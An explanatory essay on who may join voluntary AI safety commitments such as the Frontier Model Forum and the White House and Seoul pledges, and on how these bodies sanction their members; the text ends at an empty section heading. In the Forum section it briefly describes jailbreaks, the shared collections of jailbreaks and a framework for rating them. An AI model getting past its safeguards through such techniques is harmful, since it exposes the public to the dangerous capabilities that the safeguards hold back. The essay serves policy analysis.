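# Who is admitted to voluntary AI safety commitments, and who can be excluded

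## Why it matters who may join a voluntary commitment

A voluntary AI safety commitment is an AI company's promise to take precautions that no law requires in that form. The company may promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, publish its safety rules, or hold back a release if the tests go badly. Many of these promises concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Companies often make these promises alongside competitors, by signing a common text or joining an organisation. A commitment body is any organisation, register or signed pledge through which companies make such commitments. Its membership gate is the rule that determines which companies may join, together with whoever applies that rule.

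Voluntary commitments differ a great deal in who may join. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out one way of meeting the duties in the Union's AI Act, is almost fully open. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), any provider of a general-purpose model, or any firm that might become one, can sign by emailing a form that a senior executive has completed. There is no deadline, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. Euronews, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), counted Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first to sign, while Meta chose not to.

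The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation of AI companies, chooses its members. Under the criteria on its *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing the models' risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and agree to fund the forum's safety work for at least three years. These criteria exclude careful firms that lack the means to build or deploy a frontier model. They also exclude firms that have a frontier model but no published guidelines, even though such firms could sign the European code.

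### Clubs, free riders and a shared name

Restraint costs money, and much of the benefit goes to everyone. If one developer's testing prevents an accident, its competitors also avoid public anger and hurried legislation, even if they tested nothing. Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without bearing its cost. Jennifer Nash, writing on the environmental codes of American trade associations, observed that firms can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining.

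A commitment body needs a benefit that it can keep from outsiders. The political scientists Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, based their account of voluntary environmental programmes on this point, drawing on the economic theory of clubs that James Buchanan started in 1965. A club good is something that one member can use without leaving less for the others, and that the club can withhold from non-members. The usual example is a golf course with a membership fee. In a voluntary programme, the club good is mostly the programme's good name, which only participants may use with customers, investors and officials. In return, they must do what the programme requires, and any fee is small compared with the cost of doing so.

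An excludable benefit is something valuable that members get and the body can deny to everyone else. For an AI company, it might be a label, early warning of a threat that another member has spotted, or more lenient treatment from a regulator. Members can get lenient treatment even when nobody has promised it. The US Environmental Protection Agency told firms that they would get no preferential treatment for joining its 33/50 programme, a voluntary scheme to cut releases of certain toxic chemicals. Yet Potoski and Prakash report research by Innes and Sam in which inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for non-participants. The benefit may also be just avoiding a penalty. Investors in a hazardous industry may not reward a firm for joining a programme that all its rivals have joined, but still value it less if it stays out.

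Companies in an industry share part of their reputation, and no club can reserve that part for its members. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the management scholars King and Lenox described how the public judges an industry's members together, so that a few poor performers can lead to regulation of them all. With Michael Barnett, they later called this shared reputation a "reputation commons", by analogy with a pasture or fishery that any one user can spoil.

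In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King collected stock market evidence that one firm's trouble can hurt its rivals. When one drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rival firms' shares lost 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. After the deadly tampering with the painkiller Tylenol, makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion, by one estimate. Barnett and King add that these studies do not isolate why rivals' shares fall. Investors may expect angry customers, a new law that covers every firm, or the same hidden fault in the rival's product.

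A body that wants to protect the industry's shared reputation has reason to admit every firm, especially the worst ones, and some trade associations do make their safety code compulsory for members. If membership is meant to set firms apart, the body has reason to be selective, because, as Potoski and Prakash point out, a programme with universal membership would do little to identify the leaders.

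Admitting every firm risks adverse selection, the tendency of a weakly policed body to attract the firms that most need its good name and least deserve it. According to King and Lenox, membership attracts these firms as a kind of insurance. A firm with a poor record expects accidents, lawsuits and campaigns against it, and when they come it can point to its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. Membership also hides differences between firms. Without a common code, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from how they responded. A common code makes them look alike. In the chemical industry, King and Lenox found that firms that polluted more than their sector's norm were more likely to be members. Economists distinguish adverse selection from moral hazard, in which a firm joins in good faith and then reduces its efforts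 because membership has taken the pressure off. Admission rules can reduce adverse selection, but moral hazard arises after a firm has joined, so the body has to use inspection and penalties to deal with it.

### Gates and sanctions

The simplest condition of entry is a signed promise, as in the European code. Signing requires almost nothing of the applicant at the time, so it excludes nobody unless someone later checks whether the promise was kept. A capability test, like the Frontier Model Forum's, limits membership to firms that can build or run the systems in question, but it doesn't assess whether they behave well. A test of past conduct does, though it favours established firms because a new company has no record to show. Some American government programmes use this kind of test, admitting only firms with a history of superior environmental performance.

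A body may also require applicants to pay a fee or pledge funding over several years. In other cases the sponsor invites participants, as when William Reilly, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency, wrote to the companies he wanted in the 33/50 programme. Invitations let the sponsor target the firms that matter most, but they leave other firms with no criterion to meet and nothing to appeal against. Existing members may also vote on each applicant. They probably know the applicant's business better than any official does, but they are also its competitors, and competition law limits what they may do to keep a rival out. Many bodies combine several of these methods.

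What happens after admission depends on the sanction ladder, the ordered set of penalties that a body can apply. The first step is often an offer of help. This can be useful because some firms, especially small ones, fall short through ignorance or lack of staff, and punishing them would teach them nothing. The next step is private embarrassment. King and Lenox describe the effect of revealing a laggard's results in a closed meeting of chief executives. The body can then publish the names of firms that fall short, fine them, suspend them, and finally expel them. At the top of the ladder, it may hand its findings to a public regulator, as the American nuclear operators' institute has done.

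Scholars disagree about how much enforcement a voluntary body needs. Some hold that meetings, shared norms and the exchange of good practice change behaviour without formal penalties. Others expect firms to exploit any programme that cannot punish them. Potoski and Prakash treat the power of norms as an empirical question. They identify three "swords" against shirking (outside audits, disclosure of results, and sanctions) and think the right mix depends on the kind of firm and the audience the programme has to convince.

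### When the threat of expulsion works

A little arithmetic shows how much a body can ask of expulsion. Let B be the excludable benefit of a year's membership, c the yearly cost of complying, and p the chance that the body catches and expels a member that cheats. An honest member ends the year with B − c. A cheat saves the cost and keeps the benefit unless the body catches it, so it can expect (1 − p)B. Honesty pays when the honest sum is at least as large as the cheat's, which reduces to

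pB ≥ c.

Suppose membership is worth $13 million and compliance costs $10 million. A member that complies gains $3 million, while one that cheats gains the full $13 million unless it is caught, in which case it gains nothing. The probability of detection, p, must therefore be at least 10/13, or about 0.77, to remove the incentive to cheat. If p is only 0.5, a cheat can expect to gain $6.5 million. Few voluntary bodies inspect their members closely enough to catch three-quarters of cheats.

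If the benefit falls to 6, the required p is 10/6. This is more than 1, so no threat of expulsion works, because even a firm that is certain to lose its membership gives up 6 and saves 10. An honest member would lose 4 a year by belonging, so honest firms with these costs stay away, and only firms that intend to cheat have a reason to join. This is adverse selection, and better detection can at most keep such firms out, not make them comply.

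A fine F changes the condition to p(B + F) ≥ c. With B back at 13, a fine of 12 lowers the necessary p from 0.77 to 10/25, or 0.4, which a decent programme of audits might achieve. But if a firm can resign to avoid the fine, it loses only its membership, and the necessary p returns to 0.77. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) notes that expulsion may for this reason be the only punishment a voluntary programme really has. A deposit paid on joining would solve this problem but make it harder to join. Competition law also often restricts the penalties that firms in one industry can impose on each other.

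This simple model covers a single year, and that makes it too gloomy. A firm that expects to be in business for decades stands to lose every future year of membership as well. Van 't Veld and Kotchen work out the case in which membership goes on indefinitely and expulsion is permanent. In the notation used here, and counting B after any club fees, their condition is

B − c ≥ c(1 − δ)(1 − p)/p,

where δ is the value today of a dollar due next year. If δ is 0, the future counts for nothing and the condition shrinks to the one-year rule. If δ is 0.9, the firm with B = 13 and c = 10 stays honest once p reaches 0.25, a third of the earlier figure. Patience does nothing for the body whose membership is worth 6, though. The left side is then −4, the right side is never below zero, and a long future of losses is no inducement to anyone. A firm that thinks a race will be over in two years also behaves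 more like the one-year firm, however long it has existed.

In another respect the model overstates how well expulsion deters cheating, because it assumes that every cheat the body catches leaves at once, loses the whole benefit and never returns. Suppose instead that the body detects every cheat but is willing to expel only half of them. The effective p is then 0.5, and the one-year condition fails at B = 13. The body has a strong incentive to be lenient when the offender is one of a few large members that pay for its staff. Van 't Veld and Kotchen assume that the club commits in advance to punishing cheats, for instance by giving the job to an outside auditor, since it might otherwise renegotiate the punishment after catching one.

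Their results also depend on whether outsiders can see expulsions. If customers cannot see them and the club cannot limit its size, firms keep joining until cheating is profitable. Customers who expect this will trust the label only if monitoring is perfect. A body that removes members quietly therefore loses much of the deterrent effect of expulsion.

The last omission is a state backstop, meaning a public authority that can act against a firm when the voluntary body fails or the firm stays outside it. A firm cannot cancel a state fine by leaving the voluntary body. The European code has a backstop of this kind. A provider that does not adhere to the code still has to meet the AI Act by other means, must explain how its measures do so, and according to the European Commission may face more requests for information and for access to its models. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise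 and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a researcher who co-wrote the chemical industry study concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of government regulation or the coercive power of non-governmental organisations, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. However, industries often set up such programmes to ward off regulation, and to the extent that they succeed, they weaken the threat that disciplines their members.

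### A strict gate or a loose one

Demanding standards make membership more valuable but deter firms from joining. Nash studied voluntary programmes run by government agencies and found that those offering the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, which she attributed to their design. Small numbers might not matter if the firms that joined were laggards that then improved, but strict programmes tend to attract firms that were already behaving well, and their membership changes little.

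A voluntary commitment can still work when its admission rules are loose. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is open to any firm willing to bear the cost of setting up and maintaining the required system, however bad its record. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared 3,709 American industrial facilities, of which 151 were certified. It estimated that certification cut the share of months a facility spent in breach of air pollution rules by about 8 percentage points, against an average of 11% for the whole sample. The estimate relies on a statistical correction for the kind of facility that chooses to join, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Still, the result is plausible, because setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, and auditors came back every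 year. The expense and the inspections provided most of the screening that the admission rules did not.

Some programmes try to combine broad admission with high standards by grading membership, as the LEED scheme for green buildings does with its certified, silver, gold and platinum levels. Grading suits a field where a poor performer does limited damage, but frontier AI has few firms, and an accident at one could undo the good conduct of the rest. Strict admission rules leave the riskiest developer outside, free of the members' duties and still able to ruin their reputation along with its own. Under loose rules, the same developer can sign, show its signature to customers and ministers, and go on as before until somebody catches it.

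## The Frontier Model Forum: admission by capability and safety record

The Frontier Model Forum set strict membership requirements. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It focuses on the most serious risks of frontier models, such as their use in making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), its executive director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the forum still had those six members.

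The forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, a tax category that American trade associations use, though it has a policy against lobbying. According to the forum, its members' fees pay for its work and their representatives make up its operating board. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each company, four of whom work in policy or public affairs. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six companies paid equal shares, each contributed about $500,000 in the second year, which is very little for companies of their size but a sixth of the forum's income. Expelling a member would cut the forum's budget by that much. Competition law also limits what a board of competitors may do to a rival.

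### What an applicant must show

The forum's criteria cover capability, safety record and willingness to contribute. A company can meet the capability test by showing that it can either develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, so a cloud company that mainly sells access to other developers' models could meet it.

The Frontier Model Forum requires a company to publish safety guidelines and conduct reviews that can delay a release. The company must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and assess its models throughout their life. It must support outside research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. Members also commit to three years of funding and to taking part in the forum's workshops and activities.

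The applicant supplies the evidence for all of this. The published criteria include no role for an outside auditor and no minimum standard for the guidelines or the reviews. A company could still qualify if its reviews had never delayed a release, as long as they might delay one in the future.

This matters because a company can have a safety framework that is weak. All six members have published one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Four of these companies are in the forum or belong to a member. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found the frameworks fuller than before but concluded that they had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement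 of who makes the decision. Membership is therefore decent evidence that a company has a safety process, but poor evidence that the process would stop a dangerous release.

The criteria were vaguer at the launch. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) lists them as developing and deploying frontier models, being dedicated to making them safe, and being willing to take part in joint projects and share research. In the copy of the launch announcement on Longterm Wiki, the safety condition is a "strong commitment" to frontier model safety, which almost any AI company would claim to have. The later requirements for published guidelines, and for reviews that can halt a release, are more specific and easier for an outsider to check.

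The wording of the capability requirement became looser, so a company could qualify before it had a frontier model of its own. The 2023 text called for companies that develop *and* deploy frontier models. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Frontier Model Forum said they had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" such models and had a record of building safety measures into development.

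A company that wants to join emails the forum. The forum has not published who decides on applications, how any vote works, or whether a rejected company can appeal. It also has not published any rule for suspending or expelling a member, though its private agreements may contain one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists announcements from the launch to the summer of 2026. They include one round of admissions, for Amazon and Meta, and no refusals, suspensions or expulsions.

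The forum may have rejected companies without either side saying so, since both would have reasons to keep quiet. But the silence means that customers and officials can't tell whether the forum screens applicants carefully or has simply had few of them. It also leaves a member that is considering breaking its commitments with no known precedent to deter it.

Three of the founders may want a body with more power over its members. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported plan for a new organisation modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules for its member firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. If the plan goes ahead on that model, the new authority would have a graduated scale of penalties, whereas the forum has never published one.

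### A frontier that moves

Admitting members by capability requires a definition of the frontier, and the forum has changed its definition since 2023. The launch text, which Longterm Wiki also reproduces, defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this covered only models better than every existing one, so a model would stop qualifying once a better one appeared.

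The forum now uses a broader definition "for purposes related to its membership", which it chose to include more companies that could contribute to its work. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use a range of conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

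Suppose a single score could sum up a model's capability. Company A's best model scores 70. In January 2026, company B releases a model that scores 75. A's model still counts as a frontier model throughout 2026, because it has to beat only models that have been out for at least a year, and the best of these scores 65. In January 2027, B's model has been out for a year, so the score to beat rises to 75. If A has not released a model that scores above 75 by then, it loses its frontier status, even if its safety procedures have improved.

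In general, a model keeps its frontier status until twelve months after the wide release of the first model that beats it. A developer whose model was beaten six months ago has six months left, while one whose model will lead for another three months has fifteen. The definition therefore lets every developer with frontier status pause for some time without losing it, and the leaders can pause longest.

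A pause by the whole industry would have a stranger effect. Suppose three companies with models that score 75, 74 and 72 all agreed to release nothing new for two years. After the first year, every model on the market would have been out for at least 12 months, and only the one that scores 75 would outperform all the others. The other two companies would no longer have a frontier model, even though they had kept the agreement. This follows from the wording, though the forum presumably didn't intend it and a sensible board would ignore it.

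In practice, one model may lead in biology and trail in programming, and the forum's definition does not specify which tests count or how to combine them. The definition also counts only the time a model has been widely deployed, so if B keeps its model for internal use or offers it to a few selected customers, A does not have to outperform it. All this gives whoever applies the test considerable discretion, which helps a company the members want and could hurt one they don't.

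It is unclear whether the test applies after admission, but in practice it is probably only an entrance test. The 2024 announcement describes what Amazon and Meta had to show to join, the forum has published no timetable for retesting members, and no member has publicly lost its place by falling behind. However, the criteria are conditions that "member firms" must meet, and the definition is used for membership purposes in general, so both could cover a review of existing members.

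If so, a member that slows down for safety is at little risk at first. The capability criterion requires the expertise and resources to build or deploy frontier models, and a laboratory that pauses doesn't immediately lose its staff and computers. It might also have a better model that it has decided not to release, and it could offer that model as evidence, because the definition requires only the comparison models to be widely deployed.

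An outsider that slows down is in a worse position. If a new developer stops at 70 because it doesn't yet know how to make a stronger model safe, it might apply to join a year or two later with an excellent safety record and a model that others overtook long ago. It would then have to persuade its competitors that it could have built a frontier model if it had wanted to. The criteria are in some tension, because one requires a company to be willing to delay a model and another may count a long delay against it. The forum could remove the conflict with a short rule that a deliberate pause for safety does not affect a company's eligibility.

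### What only members receive

Most of what the forum produces is free to everyone. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. It has also helped distribute more than $10 million in research grants through the AI Safety Fund, which its founding members and several philanthropic donors support. One grant went towards the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test whether or not they are connected with the forum.

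Non-members do not receive the confidential information that members exchange. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement on sharing what they learn about threats to their models and dangers from them. The exchange is restricted to member firms, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. This information and a seat on the board are the main benefits the forum can withhold from non-members.

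The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak, which is a repeatable technique for getting past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to gain access to a model or tamper with it
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help make a weapon, attack computer systems or act on its own

Recipients may use shared information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. Judging whether another member has kept its commitments is not one of them. Members may learn a lot about each other's weaknesses, but they could not easily use this information as evidence to expel a member.

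The same brief warns against sharing arrangements that trigger a legal duty to report to the authorities, arguing that companies would then share less. This concern is reasonable, since engineers will probably describe a failure more frankly if regulators won't be told. But without such a duty, the exchange has no built-in way for the state to step in if voluntary measures fail.

Sharing is voluntary, so a member can presumably receive warnings while contributing few of its own. The forum's account of the first year is encouraging but gives little detail. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. According to the forum's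 *Privacy Notice*, the shared material can include safety classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests or answers, and occasionally users' prompts.

The May brief added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives the number of warnings, the share that each company contributed, or an example of an attack that a warning prevented. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had called the details of implementation and use unclear. The later documents explain much more clearly what members may share and how they may use it, but outsiders still can't judge how much the exchange achieves.

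There are good reasons to keep such an exchange small. A collection of working jailbreaks would be very useful to an attacker, and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. Companies also share less if they expect competitors to exploit what they reveal or lawyers to use it against them. The forum believes that sharing narrowly gets information to the technical teams that can act on it without flooding them with irrelevant reports.

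The case against limiting membership is that attackers can also target companies outside the forum. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, pointed out that the members do not include SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) or any startup or smaller company. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's. If the members fix the problem and an outsider never hears of it, the attacker can switch to the outsider's model. The public remains exposed, and if something goes wrong, the members' reputation may suffer along with the outsider's.

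The need for secrecy justifies vetting recipients carefully, but it does little to justify choosing them by the capability of their models. A small developer with good security may be a safer recipient than a large one with thousands of employees. In March 2025 the forum had already proposed three levels of disclosure for the results of biological safety tests: some for the public, some for trusted networks of experts, and some for the company alone. A similar scheme could give smaller developers a warning and a remedy without revealing the full method of attack.

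Members also have a commercial interest in the exchange. In April 2026, the Hindustan Times carried a Bloomberg report (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to detect adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which gives the new model much of the stronger one's ability at far lower cost. Distillation is adversarial when the developer does it on a large scale against the terms of service. The safety concern is that the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. But US officials estimate that copying also costs American AI companies billions of dollars in profit each year, according to an anonymous source who described the estimate to Bloomberg.

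A warning about copying can therefore protect both the public and a member's sales, even under a rule that limits its use to safety and security. Without these warnings, a small American developer outside the forum could be less competitive as well as less secure. Even the members cooperate cautiously. Just Security used distillation as an example of how fear of antitrust law deters useful collaboration. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

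The forum has partly accepted the argument for including more companies. In its February update, it planned a pilot with companies outside the forum, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. In June, Meserole said all members were parties to the agreement but mentioned no outside participant. A pilot that starts with frontier developers might include SpaceXAI, but it would not help startups at first.

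The forum has made some of its work on jailbreaks public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* announced a method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. The method combines scores for how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the technique is to use and how easy it is to discover. Outsiders can comment until 21 December 2026. Executives from five of the six members endorsed the method in the announcement. No Meta executive did, but that alone does not indicate that the company has left the forum.

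Wider sharing would make membership less valuable. It would lower B from the earlier arithmetic, the excludable benefit that a company would lose on expulsion, and so weaken the threat of expulsion. For the forum this loss matters little, because the threat is already weak. The forum has no published expulsion rule and no known expulsion. Wider sharing would also help more developers close vulnerabilities, and each one that does leaves attackers with one fewer target.

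### Companies outside the forum

Several outsiders appear to meet at least the requirement for published guidelines. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, lists twelve developers with such policies. Six are the forum's members, and the others are xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic. Some of these may fail the capability test, and some may not want to pay fees or attend workshops with competitors. There is no public record that any of them applied.

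Other bodies include different companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Nvidia and xAI signed the White House's joint commitment of September 2026, but Amazon and Microsoft did not.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia led at its launch in July 2026, looks even more like a rival group. Its 37 founders included Microsoft and SpaceX but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The list of founders does not show whether the alliance excluded these three leading developers or they refused to join. Evidence of exclusion would be a rejected application or a rule the companies could not satisfy, while evidence of refusal would be an invitation they declined. The companies may have disagreed with the alliance's aims, preferred to wait, or never discussed joining.

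Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance in December 2023. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing, and suggested that four of them had perhaps stayed away because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Meta joined the forum five months later, so leading the alliance did not keep it out. Microsoft likewise helped to found the Open Secure AI Alliance while remaining in the forum. Nvidia and SpaceX are still not members of the forum, and it is not public whether they ever asked to join.

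## Pledges signed at a government's invitation, 2023 to 2026

Three times since 2023, a government has brought AI companies together to sign a common set of safety promises. Officials, rather than a board of competitors, assembled each list of signatories. They described the companies as industry leaders but, unlike the Frontier Model Forum, published no test for admission, so a company that wasn't invited had no obvious way to earn an invitation.

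### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, after launching its own AI product. The commerce secretary and the White House chief of staff were among the officials who convened the second group, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the September fact sheet.

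The companies made eight promises. They would have testers try to make their models misbehave, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. They would also study AI's risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

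The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, citing GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the current frontier. Companies such as Salesforce and Palantir were unlikely to build such a model, so they would have promised very little by signing that version. In September the White House changed the text to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. This meant that every new signatory was promising something, but it also applied the same promises to very different businesses. Some companies promised to protect model weights even though they mostly did not develop models.

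*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

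The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or four. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off to publish something, while the others had at least 15.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies rule that out.) Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, met two of the three indicators. The gap is serious because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about their security, but at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without helping a thief.

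A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company could have kept a promise without publishing proof, and only one of the eight promises required public reporting. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, but companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically, and the other eight averaged 84%. The promise to protect children was so vague that Meta earned the point by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

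The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories also did better than the September group, averaging 69% against 45%. These two results are hard to separate, because the July group consisted of the forum's six current members and Inflection, which scored 37%.

Forum membership itself earned a company some points, because the researchers accepted it as evidence that the company shares information about risks. But one indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points, a tenth of the gap between members and non-members. Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments already suited the early signatories' business practices. If so, the White House had first invited the companies that needed to change least, and the scores are weak evidence of how much signing changed companies' conduct.

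Nothing happened to the companies with low scores. The White House had created no system for monitoring the promises or reporting progress to the public, and a company that broke one faced no penalty. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some, including Inflection, explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The new administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not cancel the companies' promises, which remain in place.

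### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, and the list was far more international than the White House's. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

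The hosts gave no criteria for this selection. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) simply described the sixteen as the most significant AI technology companies in the world. The organisers approached several Chinese companies before the summit, but only one of them, Zhipu, signed, according to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, calls the participants "self-selected", which is only partly right because companies could decide whether to sign only after the organisers had chosen to ask them.

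Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, just before the next summit, in Paris, bringing the total to 20. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, the start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

The Seoul promises were more specific than those of 2023. Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks, which levels of risk it considers intolerable, and how it would keep its models below those levels. If it could not do so, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The original signatories were to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit in early 2025. Outsiders can at least check whether a company has kept its promise to publish.

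Eight of the 20 have not published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had released nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks in a framework, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A lenient judge might accept these substitutes and count six failures instead of eight.

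The number of published frameworks seems to have stayed the same since late 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, counted twelve as of December 2025. *Silent Revision* (2026), a September paper on how companies edit these documents, also gives twelve. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to June 2026, confirmed that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework.

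The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also the American company Inflection and the French company Mistral. Of the two signatories from the Emirates, G42 published a framework and the Technology Innovation Institute did not. Nvidia produced its framework late, after METR had listed it among the companies that had published nothing, and without any known threat of removal.

No company appears to have lost its place. By June 2026, the log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) showed only one change to the list of signatories, the additions of February 2025. The original announcement contained no procedure for removing a signatory and no penalty for missing the deadline, so Mistral can still call itself a signatory, just as Google can. For a company without a framework, the chance of detection in the earlier calculation is close to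 1 and the chance of expulsion is close to 0.

Companies that did publish frameworks have since weakened them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have softened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a dangerous level, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's February 2026 revision removed its commitment to pause development if safety measures were inadequate. The company cited collective action problems, meaning that a developer pausing alone may do little for safety if its rivals carry on.

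The Seoul text makes this kind of retreat easy, because each company sets its own limits and can weaken them while still having a framework. Outsiders may also miss the change because, as *Silent Revision* points out, the existing grading schemes all assess a framework at a single moment. The Midas Project, a non-profit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

Several important Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024 they joined 15 other Chinese companies in signing separate AI Safety Commitments, sponsored by China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under the industry ministry's guidance. Singer found much of the wording similar to Seoul's, including promises to test models for severe threats, but the Chinese text puts less weight on limits that a company must not cross.

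The Chinese pledge may have stronger backing than its wording suggests. Later Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes built on recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020, so a company that signs one of the alliance's pledges may reasonably expect parts of it to become law. But disclosure has been poor so far. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

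California and New York have turned part of the Seoul pledge into law. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027 and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Removing a signatory from the Seoul list would add little to these penalties if the laws cover it, and the list carries no penalty for developers they don't cover.

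### The accord of September 2026

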